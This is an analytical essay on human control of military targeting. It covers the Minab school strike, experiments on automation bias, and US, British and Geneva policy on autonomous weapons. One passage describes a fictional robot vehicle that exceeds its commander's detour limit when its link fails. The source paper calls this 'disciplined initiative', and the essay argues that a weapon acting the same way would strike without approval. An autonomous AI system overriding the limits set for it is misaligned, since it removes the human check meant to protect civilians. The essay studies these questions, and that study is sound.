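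The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that officials planned to withhold the Pentagon's own report on the strike until after the elections at the earliest, although investigators had nearly finished it months before. A United Nations fact-finding mission published its inquiry in September. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the American failure to update the database and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, but it is not a court. The Pentagon declined to comment on its findings.

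Minab is a better example of approval that adds nothing than of software choosing a target against the evidence people gave it. People misclassified the building, and the missiles hit what staff had approved. A reviewer with the same database entry would probably have approved the strike even if given an hour, but might have refused it in two minutes if given a recent satellite image.

### What experiments show about automation bias

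Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice from a machine, or to miss something because the machine gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject a machine's advice when it is right. The crew of the USS Vincennes may have done this in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

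In a 2022 experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults from nine countries for both mistakes. After five practice rounds, each participant had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings, wing tips and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was correct. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more relied on it more sensibly.

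In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it, compared with 18.2% for the other group. Both estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI, trust in it and skill at the task.

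The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). For the public, the two figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

This is encouraging for armed forces, although it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The study adjusted for this and still found a gap. But the public also took the test three years earlier, before many people had much experience with AI.

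Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. The study describes counting only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but it seems to have counted nearly all AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the study counts 516. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. If so, the experiment provides little evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

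The experiment probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in a real headquarters. Participants answered before they received any advice, whereas a person looking at a labeled yellow box sees the software's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A targeting system should do much better, but earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Because all the advice was explicit, the experiment also could not test whether people miss problems that software fails to flag, which is what officials described at Minab.

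Research on automation bias outside the military is mixed. The review *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Much of the evidence for it came from paid online workers who had reason to finish quickly and were judging things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own work. Targeting staff are also experts, and their decisions have very high stakes. But if their unit rewards them for the number of targets they process, they have the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

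### When approval amounts to a choice

A person who presses "approve" has formally made a choice, but she has chosen the target in a meaningful sense only if she was able to find out whether the software was wrong and to act on what she found.

Review time is the easiest condition to measure, but the time needed depends on the target. A warship at sea may take a minute to check, while a house may take hours of watching. A single minimum for all targets would be too long for the ship or far too short for the house. It would make more sense to set a minimum for each type of target and let reviewers take longer without asking permission.

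The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the proposal. At Minab, a fresh image or the analyst's note from 2019 would have been independent of the old classification, but even a careful new summary of the same database would not have been. CSIS reports that large language models now help Maven's users query their data in ordinary language and find patterns in thousands of detections. This may save a lot of time, but a summary that reads like a second opinion could be based entirely on the record the reviewer is supposed to be checking.

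The reviewer also needs real alternatives to approving a strike. In the demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user who has selected a target can compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to strike. These choices are useful, but they all lead to a strike. The reviewer should be able to reject the target, ask for another look or put off the decision as easily as she can approve it. Tired people will approve more targets if refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click.

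The rate at which reviewers refuse proposals shows whether their review makes a difference. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers refuse 10. Even if every refusal is correct, they have approved 90 wrong targets. If they never refuse a proposal, their approval does not change which targets the force attacks, so it is hard to say that the reviewers chose them.

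The rate at which reviewers refuse proposals is, by itself, weak evidence of how well they check them. Reviewers could be refusing sound proposals and approving bad ones, and a very low refusal rate may be reasonable if the software is very accurate. A better test would be an exercise that mixes proposals the trainers know to be wrong with ordinary ones and counts how many of the wrong ones the reviewers catch. Replaying old cases such as Minab would avoid the danger of putting false targets into a live system.

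Whether the reviewer has plenty of time, independent information and real alternatives matters more than whether she gets one proposal or a list, the distinction Sharkey draws. But even a reviewer with all three doesn't control which candidates reach her, so a force that relies on approval should also have people regularly check what the software leaves out and who sets its threshold.

### Software that checks people

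The strongest reply to these worries is that people made such mistakes long before Maven, and that software can catch some of them. According to Maven's first director, analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A force could use the time saved to examine each target more closely instead of attacking more targets.

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistent or disqualifying details that human reviewers may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. No public count shows how many they caught or missed, but the idea is sensible. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to compare old and new images of a site, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours. If software compares them all and flags 50 that have changed,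 checking those takes 25 hours, so a small team could repeat the process every week.

The danger is that staff will treat the other 950 sites as safe. Central Command's staff reportedly made this error when they assumed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence. The assumption is more tempting now because the software does look for outdated intelligence. Having analysts check 50 randomly chosen unflagged sites would take another 25 hours and show roughly how often the software misses a change.

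Software that checks targets may be safer than software that proposes them, because a false alarm usually leads only to a delay or a missed opportunity. If the software wrongly flags a barracks as a school, somebody looks at the barracks again. This is a good reason to give software more freedom to stop or delay strikes than to propose them, although a delay in battle can also lead to deaths.

### What the screen and the staff would need

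Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people engage critically with the advice and check it independently. Explanations alone can backfire. If they are too simple or too demanding, they can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Together with the mistakes at Minab, this suggests some fairly specific requirements:

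- The reviewer looks at the image and records what she thinks it shows before the software's label appears.
- The screen gives the date of the newest image and the date when somebody last confirmed what the site is used for. If either is too old for that type of target, the system blocks approval until someone has looked again.
- Reports that come from the same original source appear as one report.
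- Evidence against the proposal appears beside the evidence for it, including notes from other databases.
- The reviewer can see how often the software has been wrong about this type of target in similar conditions.
- A second reviewer judges the target without knowing what the first decided, and a specialist in civilian harm looks at any target near civilians.
- The system records how long each review took, what the reviewer opened and whether she refused.

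Most of these would slow reviewers down, and some need staff the Pentagon has been cutting or failing to hire. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

The number of reviewers should limit the number of targets. If each target needs 30 minutes from each of two people, and a person can do careful work for eight hours a day, then reviewing 1,000 targets a day would require 125 reviewers. Twenty reviewers could handle 160 a day, so they could still prepare 1,000 targets properly in just over six days if they started early. The oldest files would then be almost a week out of date, so the force would also have to check each site again shortly before the strike. Preparing early is hard for a country under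 attack, but the United States and Israel chose the day their campaign began.

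## Command, veto and accountability as rival core tasks

Leaders in the United States and Israel decided to attack Iran before any reviewer approved a target for the first day. That decision may well be more basic than the choice of any building or launcher. Some people think the power to stop an attack, or having someone accountable for it, matters most. One philosophical account of control omits target selection.

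People can command a strike, veto it or answer for it without much difficulty when they have not chosen the specific target, and it is not rare for them to fail at these tasks when they have. This suggests that choosing the target is not the core human function, although it still matters more in some strikes than in others.

### Command: deciding to use force, and why

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that the debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on the wrong part of targeting. Ekelhof, a legal researcher, attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than 50 military practitioners. She found that people exercise control throughout the process, starting with the political leaders who approve target sets. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting, long before anyone fires a weapon.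 She concludes that software that determines what those staff see can influence targeting as much as software in a weapon, "potentially even more so".

Ekelhof also cites research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depends on the whole process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. This is a good reason to look beyond the weapon, but it doesn't show which decision matters most. She leaves out self-defence systems such as Patriot and Phalanx because no elaborate planning precedes each engagement, so her argument applies least to some of the weapons that already pick their own targets.

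Two papers with the main title *Meaningful Human Command* go further and treat command as the central human task. In one, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. They think such control defeats the purpose of an autonomous system, especially when an enemy jams the communications link. They would instead extend *mission command* to machines. Under this practice, a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it.

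Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example that involves no strike. A commander orders a robot vehicle to take a wounded soldier to surgery, stay concealed and avoid delay. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves this afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues count the detour as "disciplined initiative", meaning independent action that serves the commander's purpose.

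That kind of initiative would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a commander sends one to destroy launchers that are shelling a town, and orders it to get approval before attacking within 300 metres of a house. The link fails, and the weapon finds a launcher 250 metres from a farmhouse. If it put the purpose of the mission above the limit, as the vehicle did, it would attack without approval. Unlike a longer drive, the strike could kill people in the farmhouse before the commander could review the decision.

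### Orders written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) proposes a stricter kind of command, in which an *advance control directive* would set out what an autonomous system may do while people can't intervene. The directive is modelled on the documents in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. It would describe the system and its weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the authorised missions, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Commanders would prepare it in simulations that slow down very fast events and speed up very slow ones, so that they could think about each decision at a human pace. Unlike the robot vehicle, the system could take only the actions they had authorised.

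Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. A lot of evidence shows that patients' directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and no conversation covers every possibility. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for. This is plausible for one of the paper's examples, a torpedo sent to disable a ship, but much less so for a weapon in a town. The analogy is also limited because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander mostly approves risks to other people, and better planning can't change that.

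It isn't always clear that the person who wrote the order made the decision. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues think that a guided torpedo only carries out a decision people made at launch. They are less sure that this is true of a mine set to explode when it recognises a certain ship's sound, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The more freedom a machine has to interpret its orders, the harder it is to say that people had already decided.

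People can exercise command without choosing the specific target. Suppose a commander wants to suppress air defences for two hours so that helicopters can rescue a stranded crew. She sends a weapon to a stretch of coast where, according to good intelligence, only enemy military radars operate. She has decided why, where and for how long to use force, and against what kind of target, but the weapon picks the individual radar.

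A person can also choose a target when command has failed. A pilot might correctly identify an ammunition truck and destroy it during a ceasefire that his government has ordered him to respect. He chose the target carefully, but nobody with authority had decided to use force. Ekelhof quotes US Air Force doctrine on a less dramatic failure, in which staff absorbed in daily details slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

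However, a requirement for human command alone is too easy to meet. "Destroy the enemy's vehicles in this province this week" meets it, because the order has a purpose and comes from someone with authority. To protect civilians, such an order needs narrower limits on place, time and kind of target. A commander who sets those limits is choosing a class of targets, so command can't fully replace selection.

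### The power to stop an attack

Under a veto rule, a strike goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, so she needs enough warning to notice the planned strike, judge it and stop it. Suppose these steps take 3, 8 and 2 seconds. A ten-second warning is then too short for her to stop the strike. Thirty seconds would be enough for one weapon. But if she supervises ten weapons, with one strike due from each every minute, she can judge at most seven or eight of the ten strikes, at eight seconds each. The others go ahead unchecked, whereas under an approval rule they would not happen.

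*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) calls the requirement for an operator "in the kill chain" too loose, because the operator may know too little and the way a system presents information can bias her. In a statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the American delegation to the GGE similarly said that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". The delegation was arguing against a requirement for direct control, but the remark applies equally to a supervisor who reflexively lets strikes go ahead.

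A weak veto can also put the blame on the wrong person. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that someone with too little time or information to decide becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design. Hawley objected on similar grounds to reprimanding the Patriot officer who failed to stop the attack on the F/A-18.

They distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from *real-time control*, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control allows more time to think but relies on less accurate information about the situation, while the reverse is true of real-time control. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while keeping the ability to change them at the last minute, which seems better than relying on either kind of control alone.

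A supervisor can have an effective veto over an attack without having chosen the target. A weapon over an empty desert might find a vehicle, send her a clear picture and circle for two minutes before attacking. If she studies the picture and lets the attack continue, she has come close to choosing the target. She has the same power to stop the attack if she looks away, but then nobody has judged whether the vehicle should be a target.

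An artillery observer may choose a particular building from which soldiers are firing. The shell takes 40 seconds to arrive, and nobody can call it back if a child runs to the door after ten seconds. Few people would say that the gun was outside human control. If every strike had to allow a veto after firing, most artillery would be unacceptable. A veto matters more for a weapon that spends hours searching for a target.

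### Someone who answers for the attack

Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. They argue that people make a series of decisions before any such weapon is in use, so "a chain of responsibility is always present". Investigators can therefore find people who took part, but those who argue that responsibility gaps exist deny that any of these people could have known the weapon would hit a farmer's truck, and the chain of decisions doesn't show that they could.

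For Devitt, a commander who signs a directive is morally responsible for it only if she decides freely, knows the circumstances and can act on her intentions. She would not meet these conditions if her staff gave her only the information that would get her to sign. Devitt also wants responsibility to rest with specific people. Australia has considered making companies liable for accidents while their software drives a car, but Devitt thinks war is different, because states use force for political ends and other countries must be able to judge whether that force was legitimate.

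Accountability is hard to achieve when many people contribute to an attack. Ekelhof notes that spreading decisions across the targeting process provides more opportunities for checks. But new software can shift responsibilities within that process, and if nobody plans for the shift, there may be no one accountable.

Somebody can answer for a strike on a target that nobody chose. Suppose the weapon on the coast hits a civilian harbour's radar that intelligence had missed. The commander can explain what she knew, why she thought the coast was safe and which risk she accepted. An inquiry can decide whether she was careless, and her government can pay for the damage. By contrast, a militia fighter might choose a particular house and fire a rocket at it, and nobody will answer for the strike if he then disappears into a group that keeps no records and that no state investigates.

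Accountability also has little value as the only requirement. An army could appoint one colonel to answer for every strike by its weapons. A farmer whose truck was destroyed would then know whom to blame, but he would be safer only if the prospect of blame made the colonel more careful and she had the authority to change how the army used its weapons.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account on work about free will and moral responsibility. They set two conditions for an autonomous system to remain under meaningful human control:

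- **Tracking:** the system should be able to respond both to "the relevant moral reasons of the humans designing and deploying the system" and to the relevant facts in the environment where it operates.
- **Tracing:** the system's design should always make it possible to trace the outcome of its operations back to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation".

*Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision software, quotes a fuller and more demanding wording of the tracing condition. Under that wording, it must be possible to trace what the system does to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs it or interacts with it.

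*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) describes tracking as the degree to which a system's behaviour changes in line with its controllers' reasons. A system can do this without a person steering it. Applying tracking to a strike therefore requires asking what the weapon would have done if the facts had been different.

Suppose an officer sends a weapon into a valley, and 31 minutes later it destroys a rocket launcher. The officer wanted to stop rockets from hitting a town, to spare local farmers and to respect any ceasefire. The weapon recognises vehicles by shape and heat, stays inside the valley and has no radio link.

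| If the facts had been different | What the officer's reasons required | What the weapon would have done |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle was a farm truck | No attack | Held fire, if the truck looked different enough |
| The launcher had left the valley | No attack | Held fire, because of the limit on area |
| A family had stopped beside the launcher | Wait or break off | Attacked, because it looks only for vehicles |
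| A ceasefire had begun after 20 minutes | No attack | Attacked, because nobody could tell it |

The weapon hit the officer's intended target, but it responded to only some of her reasons for choosing it. It could not detect families, so the family escaped harm only because they happened to be away. A radio link would help her call off the attack if a ceasefire began. If soldiers had closed the valley to civilians, the weapon's failure to detect families would matter much less.

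Whether the tracing requirement is met depends on its wording. Suppose the officer knew the valley but believed the weapon could detect bystanders, while its engineer knew it couldn't but didn't know where the officer would use it. Investigators could trace the strike to both of them, which satisfies the looser wording. But neither understood what the weapon might do in that valley, as the stricter wording requires. Better training for the officer could fix this without anyone picking the launcher.

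The radar strike on the coast could meet both conditions even if no one chose the radar. The weapon would need to respond to the facts that matter there, for instance by breaking off if a radar stopped transmitting. The commander would need a link to recall it and an understanding of how it might fail.

People approved the site at Minab, but both conditions seem to have failed if the "system" includes the staff and databases behind the missiles. The analyst's note and the signs of a school were relevant but did not change the decision. Investigators may be able to identify the people involved, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that those who approved the strike understood they were attacking a school.

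A weapon could respond perfectly to the reasons of a commander who wants to terrorise a town. The words "relevant" and "moral" presumably exclude her reasons, but people must still agree on whose reasons count, and the laws of war settle only part of that. Tracking is a matter of degree, so they must also decide how much is enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* presents the two conditions as necessary, which leaves room for others, possibly including a requirement that a human select the target in some kinds of attack.

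### Whether selection is necessary, sufficient or part of a set

Nobody picked the radar in the strike on the coast, yet a commander, a supervisor and an investigator could all do their jobs properly, and the weapon could meet the tracking and tracing conditions. So none of the four rivals requires a person to select the target. The cases of the pilot, the artillery observer, the militia fighter and the staff at Minab show that selecting the target doesn't guarantee them either.

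A defender of selection could reply that the strike on the coast still lacks a person's judgement about that particular radar. This is true, but the judgement would add little where the commander has good reason to think that every radar is a lawful target. Selection matters most where individual targets are likely to differ from what the commander expects. A person's judgement about each target would therefore add much more if she sent a weapon to find fighters in a village, even with the same authority, records and radio link.

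Command and accountability look necessary for every strike. Nobody should accept a strike that no one had the authority to order, however carefully the pilot chose the target, or an army that never answers for its mistakes, even if it makes few. Selection and a veto can partly replace each other. An observer who picks a building 40 seconds before impact has less need of a veto, and a supervisor with a clear picture and two minutes to cancel the strike can make up for much of what is lost when a weapon picks the target. If no one selects the target or can veto the strike, the protection of civilians depends on what people knew at launch and on what the weapon can detect.

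Campaigners can still reasonably concentrate on selection. Few people propose giving up command or accountability, which armies needed long before they had software, whereas autonomous weapons visibly take over selection. But a rule about the final choice of target would not cover the earlier stages of targeting that concern Ekelhof.

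## What governments require and what they have agreed

Neither US nor British policy requires a person to pick every target, and nor does the text that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026. All three allow an officer to choose a class of target rather than each individual one, but they differ on how tightly the officer must limit the weapon and who must check it first. They contain much less on software that proposes targets, which American forces used on a large scale against Iran.

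### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In the GGE, American diplomats have defended the word as deliberately flexible, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. They have also said that judgement doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand.

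The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. It must finish its attack within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. Limits of this kind make a search into a choice of target class, but the directive sets no maximum for either time or area. A forty-minute search of a valley and a week-long search of a province could both comply if the commander intended them.

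Senior officials must approve a weapon that selects its own targets before formal development starts, and again before forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive review if the military need is urgent.

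The process is demanding, but the officials approve a type of weapon rather than a particular mission. Once they have approved a weapon that hunts launchers, an officer can send it into a valley without asking them again. She and her commanders are responsible for finding out whether farmers use the road there.

Supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks don't need the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, but only if they have no mode designed to let them select their own targets. A missile with a mode for searching an area and selecting a target would therefore need the review, even if its crew had orders never to use that mode.

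The 2023 version of the directive seems to have stayed in force through most of 2026. Sari (2026) still cites it as current. In July, Tan (2026) called for an update to its definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. At the time, the Pentagon was pushing to put AI into weapons, and people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. The directive has never banned these weapons, so the Pentagon could field many more of them without rewriting it. Senior officials would only have to approve more of them or waive the review more often.

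AI companies can set stricter terms than the Pentagon does. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would not let the Pentagon use its Claude model in weapons that select and engage targets with no person involved. That restriction doesn't cover a system like Maven, in which a person approves each target. Maven ran Claude during the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

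### Britain's policy and the pressure to change it

In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under its policy, this can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the parameters within which it operates. An officer who restricts a weapon to attacking launchers in one valley for forty minutes has set its parameters, so she could meet the standard without seeing the launchers it attacks.

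Reports in 2026 often described the policy as stricter than this. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June that British officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. But the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, which covered the same debate, cited international lawyers who say no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions.

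British officials are debating whether a human must stay involved in targeting decisions. Al Carns, a defence minister, argued in May that Britain should be able to remove the human when required. One official argued, according to Semafor, that Britain's enemies would feel no need to keep a person involved. A senior military official made a similar argument in a lecture in London the previous December, warning that machines were already hunting people in Ukraine. In February the government began a review of its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems, saying it must update them for the current threat.

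The effect would depend on whether ministers kept the limits on place, time and type of target. If they removed only the final human approval, British forces would still be choosing a class of target, which the 2022 policy already seems to permit. If they also loosened the limits, it would be hard to say that anyone had chosen the targets in any of the three senses. The argument about adversaries supports removing the approval better than it supports loosening the limits, because an enemy who fires faster is a reason to save the seconds that approval takes, but not to search a wider area or accept a looser match.

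Much of this may be decided in a network before a target reaches a weapon. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect its sensors, decision-makers and weapons. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026) describes it as a "targeting superstructure" that has to work across land, air, sea and other environments. According to the paper, the web should help the armed forces identify, decide on and engage targets quickly, but its success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus. Computer Weekly lists BT, Oracle, Deloitte and the AI company Faculty among the suppliers for Asgard, a related targeting programme.

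British defence documents have described targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Suppose a network handles 200 possible targets a day and refers ten of them to an officer because they are near houses. She decides whether to strike those ten. For the other 190, people have chosen only the types of target and the rule about houses. Whoever writes the list of exceptions would have more influence over the day's strikes than the officer, and the network would never alert her to a clinic missing from the map.

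A network like this could also count as an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. A drone, a server and a gun in three different places might fit that description if they pass target data to one another and the gun fires without human intervention. If an officer approves each shot, the same equipment is a gun with a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon. The government has told a House of Lords committee that its approach to military AI is already cautious, but that assurance doesn't show which of the two it is building.

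### What other governments want

France's stated rule is firmer. According to Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, an AFP report from November 2026, France holds that a person must remain in the decision-making loop. It bans "lethal autonomous weapons systems" but permits "partially autonomous" ones. A French admiral told AFP that a commander always exercises "appropriate control", but that the form of control varies with how critical the system is and where it operates. The French rule therefore also relies on the word "appropriate", and its effect depends heavily on which weapons France considers only partially autonomous.

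Russia opposes any new restrictions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate said that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that they could make that law easier to respect. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. The American position has a similar effect, because the Pentagon's reviewers decide what counts as "appropriate" judgement, although the United States has published its procedure.

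China supports further rules within the CCW. In earlier papers it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that have several features at once, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can evolve by themselves. A weapon that searches a valley for forty minutes would fall outside that ban if an officer could recall it. Israel, which makes the Harpy, has argued that existing law is sufficient and that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, including when they design it, test it and plan its use. On that view, the officer who launches a Harpy adds her judgement to decisions others already made.

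Supporters of a treaty object to leaving this to each government. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control, and that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. In the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland wanted to keep a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC wants the same structure with its own bans and limits added (ICRC, 2026).

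A two-tier treaty would also let people choose a class of target for the weapons in the second tier. Few of these governments are asking for a person to pick every target. They disagree with the United States and Russia mostly about whether the limits should be binding and whether any autonomous weapon should be allowed to target people.

### The argument over three verbs

The GGE spent much of 2024 to 2026 on how to describe an autonomous weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a draft from November 2024 and five further drafts or partial revisions by September 2025. The recurring problem was which functions a weapon must perform by itself to fit the description. According to the Lieber Institute post, the chair's draft dropped "identify" in May 2025, leaving "select" and "engage", and restored it in December. Delegations also argued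 about whether a weapon had to perform every function on the list or only some.

Two examples show why this mattered. Suppose staff study drone video, judge that ten trucks are launchers and leave a weapon to decide which three to hit. The weapon selects the targets, but people identified them. Another weapon flies over a valley and attacks every launcher it recognises. It identifies the targets, but a government could argue that it never selects them, because it doesn't choose between launchers. Both weapons count as autonomous if either identifying or selecting is enough, but governments could claim that neither does if a weapon has to identify, select and attack targets.

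The chair revised the wording twice during the week, on 3 and 4 September 2025. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that on the last day delegations turned to new wording from the ICRC on these functions. The chair also wrote a background paper that separates identification before the weapon is activated from identification afterwards. People do part of the identifying before launch when they decide what a launcher looks like to a sensor and how close a match must be. The weapon does the rest when it compares a vehicle with those features.

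Sari thinks a list of functions is the wrong approach because people and machines share both identifying and selecting. He wanted the GGE to return to "select and engage", with selection including identification. The weapon over the valley would then count as selecting its targets, whatever its owner called it. The choice of verb would not affect the case of the ten trucks, because people had already picked them and the draft excluded weapons whose targets people pick.

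The GGE kept all three verbs, but by the final week delegations were focusing on that exclusion. A United Nations transcript records Nigeria supporting the chair's proposal to put "specific" before "group of targets". This small change did more than the verbs to settle the boundary, because it is easier to establish whether any person had picked a truck before the weapon hit it than whether the weapon "identified" the truck.

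### What states agreed in September

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a new draft of the GGE's final report. He explained that he had deleted one paragraph because delegations could not agree on a verb. Some rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked making existing legal duties look optional. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. Switzerland said the remaining text was the minimum it needed and warned against weakening it further.

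Delegations then weakened it further in talks that ran from Friday evening into the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version dropped the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, along with the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". It refers only to international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts had covered international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria gave a similar account to the preparatory meeting, complaining that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

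In the chair's summary, the text that survived has five main parts:

- It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is.
- It confirms that international humanitarian law applies and sets out related prohibitions, including on weapons that cannot comply with it.
- It requires control and human judgement so that people comply with the law in armed conflict, and specifies how they exercise them.
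- It calls for measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances.
- It includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

This summary doesn't require a person to pick the target or approve it before the strike. An officer could satisfy it by choosing a class of target, provided that her control and judgement are enough for the attack to be lawful. That condition might still rule out a search of the road that farmers use, but because of existing law rather than a new rule about selection.

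Some states think they have accepted little. Turkey's delegate told the GGE that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's view, weapons may carry out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. Turkey, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, also denied that the text shows which duties are customary law. No other state has to accept this reading, but the chair agreed to put it on the record, and nothing in his summary clearly contradicts it.

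The loss of the four technical terms matters for verification. The June draft required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and Sari had treated this as the test of whether people could hand a verification task to a machine. Under that test, an officer should be able to foresee how the weapon will tell a launcher from a combine harvester, and to account afterwards for what it did. The requirement about understanding a weapon's effects preserves some of the need for foresight, but the chair had already softened it because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure. The text now requires only that people *can* understand the effects. A government could argue that it complies if an engineer understands how the weapon fails, even if the officer who launches it doesn't.

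The text creates no legal obligations, but it still has some value. The CCW's 128 parties adopted it by consensus, so governments that disagree about much else in this area have accepted a common description of these weapons and a common reference to human judgement. An officer's lawyers or a foreign ministry can cite it, and negotiators can use it as a starting point.

### The Review Conference

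The GGE asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, to endorse this text and decide what to do next. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate a treaty, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By early September, Human Rights Watch reported 76 such states, including 70 parties, or about 55% of the CCW's membership. But the CCW works by consensus, so no majority, however large, can start negotiations if another party objects.

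Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the week.

| When | What the proposal would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or merely "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
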